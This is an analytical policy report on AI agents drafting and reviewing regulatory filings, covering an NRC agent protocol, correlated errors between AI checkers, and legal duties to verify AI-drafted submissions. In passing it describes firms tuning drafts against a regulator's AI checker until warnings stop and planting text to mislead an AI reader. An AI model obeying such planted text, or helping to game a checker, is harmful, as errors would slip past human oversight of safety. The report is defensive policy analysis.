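No person had to approve the decision to close that question. The protocol requires a signature for the regulator's agent to raise a formal request, but not for it to accept an answer. NRC staff would therefore have to look at the problems the agent found. Any it missed would be in a long record that staff could read but might not. Someone would still sign the final safety evaluation, probably relying on hundreds of closed exchanges.

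Dave and colleagues report how quickly the agents dealt with the questions in the pilot. They did not measure how many errors the agents missed, and they do not report how experts would have done on the same application.

### Where the projected savings come from

The researchers then estimated what the protocol would save in the full review of a new reactor design.

| Type of review | Time | Cost |
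|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 42 months | $89 million |
| Each side uses AI agents, without the protocol | 21 months | $54 million to $73 million |
| AI agents with the protocol | 15 months | $21 million to $44 million |

All these figures are modelled, including the conventional review, which the researchers reconstructed mainly from NuScale's. The basic cost formula is:

*cost = number of requests × hours per request × (1 − share of work automated) × hourly rate*

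The conventional review involves 4,000 requests, averaging about 89 hours each at $250 an hour. The researchers estimated how difficult the requests were by using a language model to sort 1,236 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors. They found that 95 percent had no "blocking issue", such as waiting for NRC guidance or a vendor's data.

A request can be difficult even when nothing is blocking it. The researchers class 57 percent of requests as complex, at 120 hours each, and about 80 percent of the projected savings come from these. Simple factual questions, like the one about the alarm settings, make up 12 percent of requests and cost about $0.2 million of the $89 million. The pilot therefore showed quick results on the kind of question with the least money to save.

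The automation rates are Dave and colleagues' own estimates. In their middle scenario, agents automate 72 percent of the work on complex requests with the protocol and 40 percent of each side's internal work without it. At these rates, the protocol saves $36 million more than separate agents do. Dave and colleagues attribute this gap to the slow channel between the two organisations, but more than half of it comes from assuming that agents do more of the work when they use the protocol. With the same automation rates in both versions of the formula, the gap shrinks to between $8 million and $15 million, depending on the rates used.

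The six-month difference in time rests on a different assumption, that each formal round for the hardest requests takes 5 days of processing with the protocol and 30 days without it. Over seven rounds, that 25-day difference adds up to 175 days. The 15-month total would fit within the 18-month limit for new reactors, but it also assumes that experts can check more than twelve complex drafts a day. If each check took twice as long, the same formula would give about 20 months. An agency that wanted to keep to 15 months would have a reason to rush its human checks.

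The slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compare the projected $28 million and 15 months with $500 million and seven years for NuScale. However, the $500 million paid for NuScale's whole application, while the $28 million covers only the handling of requests. The projected saving looks like 94 percent when measured against the $500 million, but it is 68 percent against the researchers' own baseline.

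### Do two AI systems miss the same errors?

When a firm's AI checker and an agency's both pass a statement, it may still contain an error that both tend to miss. Suppose each checker misses 15 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 2.25 percent of errors get past both (0.15 × 0.15). If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check catches nothing new and 15 percent get past both.

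Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If *a* and *b* are the shares of errors that each checker misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

*share that both miss = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))*

A correlation of 0 means that the misses overlap only by chance.

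| Correlation | Share of errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 15% |

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models that anyone can download to judge the same true and false claims. The average correlation between their written answers was about 0.25. At that level, two checkers would let through more than twice as many errors as a firm would expect if it assumed they were independent. The overlap could be larger in a real review, where one model judges text that another wrote.

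Using models from different developers helped less than one might hope. In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal states, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. That share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. An agency would learn more from testing a particular pair on known errors than from checking that the two models came from different developers.

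Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

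That explanation works less well for mathematics. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed 17 of the problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times as many as the overlap between pairs of models would predict. With so few problems, the exact ratio is uncertain.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models also shared some confident errors, but there were only 12 of these and the overlap could be due to chance.

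Better models should miss fewer errors, but different models may miss more of the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. None of these experiments used regulatory filings, so how strongly errors would correlate on a reactor application is unknown, but the evidence is strong enough that an agency shouldn't assume the correlation is zero.

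### Writing for an AI reader

Lawyers already advise companies to write with an AI reader in mind. In *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, Wagner tells companies to make their submissions "AI-ready" by using consistent terms, adding clear cross-references and making conclusions traceable to the data. These changes also help human readers, and they should make errors easier to find, because a checker must locate the data behind a conclusion before comparing the two.

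In *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA's new AI tool*, Tsang reports similar advice from Weave's chief product officer, who wants companies to remove ambiguous wording because it can confuse a model. Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories told Tsang that drug companies had begun getting questions about changes that occur naturally in laboratory animals. He wondered whether Elsa might flag findings that a human reviewer would accept as unrelated to the drug, and suggested that authors address such findings in advance. Doing so could save everyone a round of questions, but it could also give a reviewer a ready-made reason to dismiss a finding that the drug did cause.

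A larger problem arises if the firm can run the agency's checker, or one much like it, before filing. Suppose a draft has 100 errors and the checker finds 85. If the firm corrects those, the filing has 15 errors instead of 100. But the agency's checker will probably miss all 15, so the agency can't tell from a clean result how many errors remain.

The firm might also reword flagged sentences until the warnings stop, without correcting the errors. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since an employee with a deadline may just be trying to clear the list of warnings. The lawyers in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky did something similar by hand when they deleted the fake cases but kept the claims those cases were cited to support.

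A model can overrate a draft written to a checklist, as an experiment with medical research reports shows. In *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three reports with a standard reporting checklist in its instructions. Claude Sonnet then graded the reports on 28 items from that checklist and judged 96 percent of the items present. A human evaluator judged 82 percent present, a difference of about 12 items across the three reports. The model often missed wrong descriptions of figures, and it accepted a promise to share code "upon request" where the human wanted a public copy. A more lenient human might have come closer to the model's score.

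Some models are lenient with AI-written documents even without a shared checklist. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of the kind of document an AI company might use to show compliance with EU law. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2 percent of them as more compliant than legal experts did, and 1.7 percent as less. But GPT-5, also from OpenAI, showed almost no such bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts on a five-point scale for all but seven excerpts. An agency can therefore test models for leniency before choosing one. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate on the other measures.

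A dishonest firm could even include text meant to mislead an AI reader, so an agency should not rely only on an AI system to read a filing.

### What would make the agency's check more independent?

AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues for a total ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting because even minute errors can compromise safety. A ban would remove the risk of two AI systems making the same mistake, but it would also remove AI checks that find errors people miss, and human-written applications contain errors too. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the case for a total ban is weaker than the case for making the agency's check as different from the firm's as possible.

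Choosing a different model is the easiest step. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, a group whose errors overlapped less did better than repeated answers from one model. The agency could also change its model from time to time, as the FDA did with Elsa in March 2026, according to Wagner. This would make it harder for firms to tailor drafts to one model's tendencies, but the agency would have to test each replacement for new blind spots.

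Fixed rules are more independent, because ordinary code doesn't share a language model's tendencies. A short program could have compared the false alarm probability in the PRO-AID exchange with the number of alarms a day and flagged the mismatch every time. But someone has to think of each rule in advance.

Agencies can also find some errors without knowing the right answers, by checking whether a model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Depending on the test, this exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers looked consistent.

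In the PRO-AID exchange, the regulator's agent relied on the applicant agent's account of a report it could have requested. In the Long Mott audit, NRC staff could look at the firm's calculations themselves. Dave and colleagues suggest running audits through the protocol too. If that meant asking the applicant's agent about a calculation instead of opening it, the agency would lose one of its best checks. It could avoid this by requiring the underlying document for any number that its decision depends on. The protocol already has a message type for submitting documents and a label for proprietary ones, so this requirement would be easy to add.

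People should also audit a random sample of the questions that the agents closed. Human errors seem to overlap less than model errors, since panels of people in Kohli's study were equivalent to about four to six independent votes. Suppose 5 percent of closed exchanges hide a serious error, and an expert who checks such an exchange against the raw data notices the error half the time. Auditing 120 exchanges would then give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. At 12 hours each, the audits would take about 1,440 hours, or 5 percent of the staff time the NRC estimated for Long Mott.

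The same audit would have only about a 6 percent chance of revealing a problem that affects one exchange in a thousand. An agency worried about rare but dangerous errors would have to pick some exchanges by subject instead of at random, and have a specialist read every one about a safety limit.

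## What duties to verify already bind those who file?

A firm is legally responsible for what it files, even if the agency's reviewers and software both miss an error. Some laws punish only people who knew a filing was false, while others apply to honest mistakes or a failure to check.

In a hypothetical case, a reactor developer has a language model draft its application. The regulator requires an analysis of what happens if the plant loses power. The developer's engineers have done one, and it shows a smaller safety margin than they had hoped for, but the model leaves it out of the draft. The manager in charge skims the draft for half an hour and signs it, and nobody at the firm knows the analysis is missing.

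### Crimes that require knowledge

The main US law against lying to the government is section 1001 of the criminal title of the U.S. Code. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement to a federal body or conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The penalty is a fine and up to five years in prison, or eight in terrorism cases. The form that companies send to the FDA with an application to start a drug trial carries a warning about this law.

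The manager almost certainly did not commit this crime by omitting the analysis. An omission counts only if someone deliberately conceals something, and courts generally also ask whether that person had a legal duty to disclose it. The nuclear rules create such a duty, but the manager did not know the analysis was missing, and nobody was hiding it.

She would face more legal risk if she had avoided finding out, because US courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011). The person must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Skimming a draft in a hurry doesn't meet that test, but telling her staff to stop comparing the tool's drafts with the sources might, if they had warned her that it kept dropping analyses.

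If the signature page states that she reviewed the whole application, she has also signed a statement she knows is untrue, even though she doesn't know about the missing analysis. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the statement was material to the agency. But it is easier to prove that she knew she hadn't reviewed the whole application than that she knew about a gap in a document of several thousand pages.

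Listed companies' executives make a similar promise under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 906 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify that each annual or quarterly report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing it falls short faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. An officer who knew nothing of an omission would have a good defence.

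Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly make false statements to the federal government, exempts what parties to a court case and their lawyers submit to the judge. Judges therefore deal with invented citations mainly through their own sanctions. A firm that files the same text with a regulator doesn't get that exemption.

### Rules that cover honest mistakes

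The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9, 1987) is much stricter. It requires whatever an applicant or licensee gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", with no exception for people who didn't know. The developer in the invented case has therefore broken the rule if the missing analysis was material. Applicants who use Part 53, the agency's newer licensing route, have the same duty under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Completeness and accuracy of information*.

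Before the rule existed, a federal appeals court had already agreed with the NRC, in Virginia Electric and Power v. NRC (1978), that a company could make a "material false statement" by leaving something out, and could do so without knowing that the statement was false. The case concerned a geological fault at the site of the North Anna reactors.

The severity of the violation depends partly on what people at the firm knew. The NRC's enforcement policy has four severity levels, with level I the worst. A violation is normally level III if complete information would probably have led the agency to reconsider its position or make substantial further inquiries. It rises to level II if a company official showed "careless disregard" for whether the information was complete. It can also reach level II without carelessness if the full information would have led the agency to order an immediate halt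 to the firm's work.

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) kept its maximum penalty at $372,240 per violation per day. A firm that made an honest mistake would probably pay much less. Under the enforcement policy, a firm that fixes a problem promptly and thoroughly can often expect a notice of violation and no fine.

The policy also rewards firms that keep checking after they file. If the developer finds the omission and corrects it before the NRC relies on the application or asks about the subject, the agency will generally take no action. If the NRC asks first, it will normally take some action even if the developer then corrects the filing. The agency may also treat an innocent omission as more serious if the firm had "clear opportunities to identify the error". A firm would struggle to deny having had such an opportunity if its AI checker had flagged the missing analysis and its staff had dismissed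 the warning. The NRC (2026) revised the policy in February but did not list any changes on inaccurate information.

A separate part of 50.9 does depend on what the firm knows. Once a firm identifies information with significant implications for public safety, it has two working days to notify the NRC, unless another rule already requires a report. That period could begin when an engineer realises after filing that the agency had never seen the power-loss analysis.

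The FDA adopted its policy on "Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities" in 1991, after a scandal in which generic drug makers bribed its staff and submitted false data. The policy counts a material omission as an untrue statement. It also covers data that are unreliable because of a pattern of errors, including errors caused by negligence or poor procedures. The FDA can suspend its scientific review of a company's pending applications until the company has completed an audit and a plan to correct the problem. Separately, US drug law lets the agency withdraw an approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, whatever the applicant intended.

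One missing analysis would probably not lead the FDA to apply the 1991 policy. But language models can repeat an error much more consistently than people. AutoIND, the tool Takeda and Weave tested, left out the dose-formulation analysis every time. If a company filed several applications with the same gap, the FDA could reasonably call that a pattern, even if each manager had made only one careless mistake.

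Companies need the European Commission's approval for large mergers, and under the EU Merger Regulation the Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information. An omission can make a notification misleading. In 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for stating that it had no larger offshore wind turbine in development, when it was already offering customers a 12-megawatt model. The Commission learned about the turbine from a third party, much as opponents find many of the errors in court filings.

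### Duties to check before signing

Anyone who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its claims have support, to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule binds lawyers and people who represent themselves, and a lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. A lawyer who cites a fake case without looking it up can breach the rule even if she sincerely believed the case was real. The court may impose whatever sanction is enough to deter a repeat, but an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper.

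The patent office uses the same approach. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Signature and certificate for correspondence filed in the Office* (37 CFR 11.18), anyone who presents a paper, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The office can strike out the paper, give it less weight or end the proceedings. It can also refer a lawyer for discipline.

*Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), explains how the rule applies to AI drafts. The USPTO wrote that relying on an AI tool's accuracy is "not a reasonable inquiry" and that whoever presents a paper must review its contents. A manager who only skimmed an AI draft would struggle to show that she had reviewed it.

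Filing records can show that nobody reviewed a document. In January 2026 the patent office sought its "most serious sanctions" against a China-based company over more than 19,000 trademark submissions, as Varona (2026) reported in *USPTO Seeks 'Serious Sanctions' For Chinese Co.'s 19K Apps*. The submissions used the names of US lawyers who had not reviewed them, and some were filed within three minutes of each other. A firm that signs a 1,000-page AI draft ten minutes after generating it would leave similar evidence.

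Rule 11 is a weaker model for omissions because it requires support for the claims in a paper, and a missing analysis is not a claim. Lawyers also have a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose binding precedents against their client, but only the ones they know about. The patent office imposes a similar duty on filers. It tells them in its guidance to correct any omissions they find, and filing a paper with "known material omissions" breaches the duty of candour. An omission that nobody noticed could therefore fall outside both the duty to support claims and the duty of candour. The best argument against that reading is an earlier memo by the patent office's director, which suggests that a reasonable inquiry can include checking whether the drafting method introduced omissions.

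Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed the report being filed and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures meant to get important information to the people who write and approve its reports.

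A company can be liable even if its executives did not know about the problem. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial about $488,000 for poor disclosure controls. Its executives had made public statements about a security flaw without knowing that the company's security staff had found it months earlier. The invented case is similar, because the engineers knew the result and the manager did not. A listed company that used a model to select the contents of its annual report, with no procedure for finding what the model had left out, could face the same charge.

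Under a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rule, companies that sell electricity at market rates may not submit false information or "omit material information", according to Baker Botts, a law firm. The rule excuses a seller that used due diligence to prevent such errors, so records of its checks could protect it. In November 2025 FERC dropped a plan for a broader duty of candour but promised to keep enforcing existing duties (FERC, 2025).

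### Who would be liable in the invented case?

The table uses the same hypothetical case for each kind of filing. A model left out something required, the person responsible signed after skimming, and nobody knew about the omission.

| Law or policy | Who is bound | State of mind required | Do omissions count? | Penalty | Liable here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | Anyone | Knowing and wilful | Only deliberate concealment | Fine and up to five years in prison | No, unless the signer avoided finding out |
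| NRC's 50.9 | Applicants and licensees | None | Yes, if material | Up to $372,240 per violation per day | Yes, the firm |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | Knowing or wilful | Yes, if they distort the finances | Up to 20 years in prison and $5 million | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | Mostly knowledge | Yes, if misleading | SEC enforcement | Doubtful for the officers, more likely for the company |
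| Patent office's 11.18 | Anyone who files | None, but they must make a reasonable inquiry | Doubtful if nobody knew | Paper struck out or proceedings ended | Probably for failing to review, less clearly for the omission |
| FDA's 1991 policy | Applicants | None for a pattern of errors | Yes, if material | Suspended reviews | Unlikely for a single error |
| Court Rule 11 | Lawyers and people representing themselves | None, but they must make a reasonable inquiry | Not directly | Whatever deters a repeat | Doubtful |
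| EU Merger Regulation | Merging companies | Negligence or intent | Yes, if misleading | Up to 1 percent of turnover | Probably, the firm |

The clearest result is that the reactor developer has broken 50.9, because the omitted analysis would probably have led the NRC to ask more about the safety margin. If the analysis had shown a comfortable margin, the developer could argue that leaving it out was not material. The NRC could answer that it requires the analysis so it can judge the margin itself.

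It is less clear whether half an hour of skimming amounts to careless disregard. The manager's lawyer could point out that nobody reads every page of a large application and that she relied on colleagues to check the details. That defence is fair if the colleagues did check, but much weaker if everyone assumed the tool had got it right, especially since research on automation bias gives firms good reason to expect people to assume so.

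Prosecutors might also try to combine what different employees knew. The engineers knew about the small margin, and the manager knew what she was signing. A US appeals court accepted this kind of reasoning in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. But other courts have required at least one employee to have the guilty knowledge, which nobody in the invented case had.

None of these laws transfers the firm's duty to the company that made the AI tool. A reactor developer might be able to sue the AI vendor under their contract, but the NRC would still hold the reactor developer to 10 CFR 50.9.

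Fines alone may not persuade a firm to check more carefully. Suppose the NRC had a 5 percent chance of discovering the omission and would impose the maximum penalty for one day. The expected fine would be $18,612, the cost of about 74 hours of an engineer's time at $250 an hour. Checking a long application properly would take far longer. The prospect of a delayed permit or a penalty that builds up daily is probably a stronger incentive.

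### Agency guidance on AI-drafted documents

The patent office's 2024 guidance remains the fullest statement by a US agency on AI-drafted filings. It allows AI drafting and imposes no general duty to disclose it, although the office can ask. Signers must insert their own signatures, so an AI agent can't sign for them, even with their permission.

Patent applicants submit lists of earlier inventions that might count against them, and AI tools can now find the references and fill in the form. Under the guidance, the person who signs must have reviewed every item and should remove the clearly irrelevant ones. The office warned that giving an examiner too many references could itself break the rule, because it causes needless delay and cost.

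By contrast, 2024 guidance from Britain's Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, asks people to disclose when they have used AI to create or alter their evidence. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health went further, saying it would not treat grant applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. The NIH funds research and doesn't regulate firms, and it was concerned more with originality than with accuracy.

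The FDA made its most direct statement in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter about factory documents. The agency told a small Michigan drug maker that it should have reviewed the specifications, procedures and production records it had created with AI agents. Inspectors also found that the firm had never validated its manufacturing process. The firm replied that it hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent "never told" it.

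The FDA did not accept that excuse. It wrote that if the firm resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output used to meet the manufacturing rules. Much as in the invented case, the model's output left out a requirement and nobody at the firm knew enough to notice.

The letter applies manufacturing rules to internal records, so it doesn't establish what a company must do before it files a drug application. The FDA would probably take the same view of a filing, but it hasn't specified how much review is enough. Health Law Advisor (2026) considers a standard under which firms could review less as they gathered evidence that a tool was reliable. It argues that without a clear standard, quality staff have little reason to review less, since the agency could hold them responsible for violations.

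The NRC's page on AI for the nuclear industry, updated in November 2026, lists no guidance specifically on AI-drafted applications. The page describes a 2024 assessment that found the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides generally sufficient for AI in the activities the NRC regulates. Rule 50.9 applies however a firm writes its application, so firms are still liable without specific guidance, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate checking.

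### Guidance on AI that produces evidence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft from January 2025, covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, such as a model that predicts which patients are at risk of a side effect. The company would have to show that the model's predictions were credible enough for the decision that depended on them. Companies can easily mistake this guidance for advice on using AI to draft filings, which it does not cover.

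That guidance often doesn't cover using AI only to draft text, according to Hogan Lovells, as long as qualified people critically review the text and take responsibility for it. The ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released in January 2026, which are not formal guidance, similarly concern AI that generates or analyses evidence, according to McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*. The FDA's separate guidance on medical devices that contain AI deals with how well and how safely the devices work. A company could follow all of this advice and still have no procedure for comparing an AI-drafted summary with the studies behind it.

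Hogan Lovells warns that it can be hard to tell drafting from analysis. A model is drafting when it puts a toxicologist's list of important findings into sentences, but it is arguably analysing the evidence when it reads the study and chooses those findings itself, even if the company bought it as a writing tool. AutoIND did some of both when it summarised whole study reports.

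## What further duties have been proposed, and would they work?

Existing law makes firms responsible for false filings, but most of it doesn't specify how they should check a draft, and some of it excuses omissions that nobody noticed. Courts have gone furthest in writing more specific rules, because judges keep finding invented citations. Most of those rules make filers disclose their use of AI or certify that their sources are real. Regulators could copy these rules, and could also require firms to record the source of each statement, have someone independent check the draft, or submit to random audits.

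### Disclosing AI use

In one judge's cases at the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires every filing to include a statement of whether its drafters used generative AI. Everyone who contributed to the draft must sign. If they used AI, they must also certify that a person reviewed the AI-generated language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later, and that the citations are real. In April 2026, a court rejected a plaintiff's argument that a similar order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

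In its guidance, Britain's Planning Inspectorate asks people who use AI on their evidence to name the tool, identify the sources it drew on and label the material it created or changed.

Disclosing only that AI was used will soon provide little information, because nearly everyone will do it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If 96 of every 100 filings disclosed AI use, an agency that gave those filings extra scrutiny would save almost no time compared with scrutinizing every filing. Disclosure also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the draft, and a firm that expects extra scrutiny has a reason not to disclose.

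The Planning Inspectorate's version is more useful because an agency that knows which model a firm used can choose a different one for its own checks. The agency could also compare the number of errors in AI-drafted and human-drafted filings, which almost nobody has done.

The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) considered whether lawyers in England and Wales need rules on AI. The council's working group proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in legal arguments if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that, for trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI. According to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*, the group's principle is that lawyers should declare AI use when AI generated evidence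 that the court will rely on.

A regulator that adopted this principle would have to require disclosure for much of a typical filing. A reactor application may include arguments that the reactor meets the rules, but most of it describes tests, calculations and site conditions, and the agency relies on those descriptions as evidence.

### Certifying that sources exist and support the text

In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida replaced local courts' orders on AI use with a single statewide rule. Several local courts had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, but their requirements differed. In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the Supreme Court called these orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. It banned them starting 15 June and added a line to the statewide rule on signatures. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or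 not, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

The Florida rule applies whether or not the filer used AI, so nobody has to work out which sentences a model wrote. Signers vouch for a document's grounds only to the best of their knowledge, but the rule's new line has no such limit, so a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real would still have made a false representation.

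The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would cover more. Signers would state that they had verified the filing's accuracy, including that the citations, quotations and holdings (what the cited courts decided) are not fabricated. In appeals, they would also vouch for references to the evidence in the case, which are the closest equivalent to a firm's references to its own test reports. The court wrote that it was acting mainly because of AI, but that verification is important whether or not the filer used AI. It expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026 but had listed no final version by 22 September (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026).

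The Texas proposal may weaken one safeguard against omissions. In some petitions to appeal courts, judges can currently penalise a party for omitting "an obviously important and material fact". The amendment appears to delete that clause and keep only the penalty for misleading gaps in the documents attached to the petition.

California's proposal goes furthest in addressing citations to real sources that don't support the text, a common error by Demir's count. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to make sure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", and to verify authorities they cite to clients and opponents. The duty to verify citations to opponents would have covered the letter that introduced two fake cases into the dispute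 over a pet dog.

The California State Bar explained that fake and outdated authorities kept appearing in court documents although the existing rules already applied to AI. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, described a "growing epidemic" of such filings. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August. The proposed rules would bind only lawyers, though, and most recorded US cases involve people representing themselves.

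In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule that covers both groups. From the start of 2027, filers must certify that a person verified every cited authority and quotation, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). As one penalty, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, so the filer loses the argument that the false citation supported. A regulator could similarly disregard any claim whose source the firm can't produce. Some applicants would probably fear that more than a fine, because the agency can't approve a reactor without the claims about its safety.

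Other courts have limited their rules to AI-generated material. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a person responsible for the document to verify any part that AI produced or modified. After several rounds of editing, a firm may no longer know which parts those are. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a rule that covers AI-generated evidence as well as citations and allows penalties that can end a case.

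### Does AI need a special rule?

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule in 2023 and decided against it. The proposal, reproduced in Strench (2023), would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the rule well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned that it could lead to side disputes about the certificates.

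In June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt a special rule. It reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings for truth and accuracy, and warned that using AI would be no excuse.

The Fifth Circuit has since shown that it can punish these errors without a special rule. In February 2026 it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with hallucinated citations and her evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). Two months later, the Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers' duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use" (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

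Existing duties are enough to establish liability in many cases, but a general duty gives a busy drafter little idea of what to check. Under Florida's wording, she at least knows to look up every authority. The benefit of similar wording to a regulator would depend on its current rules. The NRC can already penalise honest mistakes, so a certificate would add little to a reactor developer's liability. It would add more where the law punishes only errors the signer knew about.

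Certification can also become a formality. The Colorado order includes sample certificates, which saves filers time but lets them paste the same sentence into every document. Firms could do the same with a general promise that "a human reviewed this filing".

A regulator could require signers to state what they checked, which would make the promise harder to sign without thinking. For example, an engineer might certify that she compared every value in the accident analysis with the calculation it came from. She would probably hesitate to sign that if she had only skimmed the chapter, and an investigator could check whether she had opened the calculations.

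### Have rules and penalties reduced errors in court?

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a certification rule on errors. New cases in Charlotin's database began to fall in the second quarter of 2026. Florida's rule had been in force for no more than two weeks by then, and the Tenth Circuit's had not taken effect, so neither can explain the start of the decline. Charlotin mainly credits better models. Henderson reports that Charlotin also credits greater awareness of hallucinations, which publicity about penalties may have increased.

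In Britain, by contrast, there is weak evidence that errors are increasing. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 suspected or confirmed cases on 3 September, and Lee's count had reached 100 by 28 October. The evidence is weak because some of the 24 additions may be older cases that he found late.

The Princeton researchers doubt that penalties alone will solve the problem. Liu and colleagues describe sanctions as "reactive and unevenly applied", and cite judges who imposed heavier sanctions because lighter ones had not worked. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* gives an example of the unevenness. The majority on a federal appeals panel only reminded a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

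The growth in cases from 2023 to early 2026 doesn't prove that penalties failed, because AI use was growing too. If AI-assisted filings tripled while lawyers' extra care halved the error rate, faulty filings would still rise by 50 percent. Florida may offer a better test, since some of its local courts had AI orders before June 2026 and others didn't. Researchers could check filings from both groups for the months before and after the change.

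### Keeping a provenance record

A certificate shows who takes responsibility for a filing, while a provenance record shows what that person checked. The record links each statement to its source and to the person who compared them. For a reactor's leak rate, the entry might give the design document, its version and page, the engineer's name and the date.

No regulator appears to have proposed requiring such a record for every statement in a filing, but parts of one already exist. Gordian's cite-only rule produces links to sources, and the Regulatory Context Protocol would require them for binding statements. The FDA's rules on electronic records require time-stamped logs of who created, changed or deleted an entry. A firm could keep the same kind of log for the sentences in its summaries.

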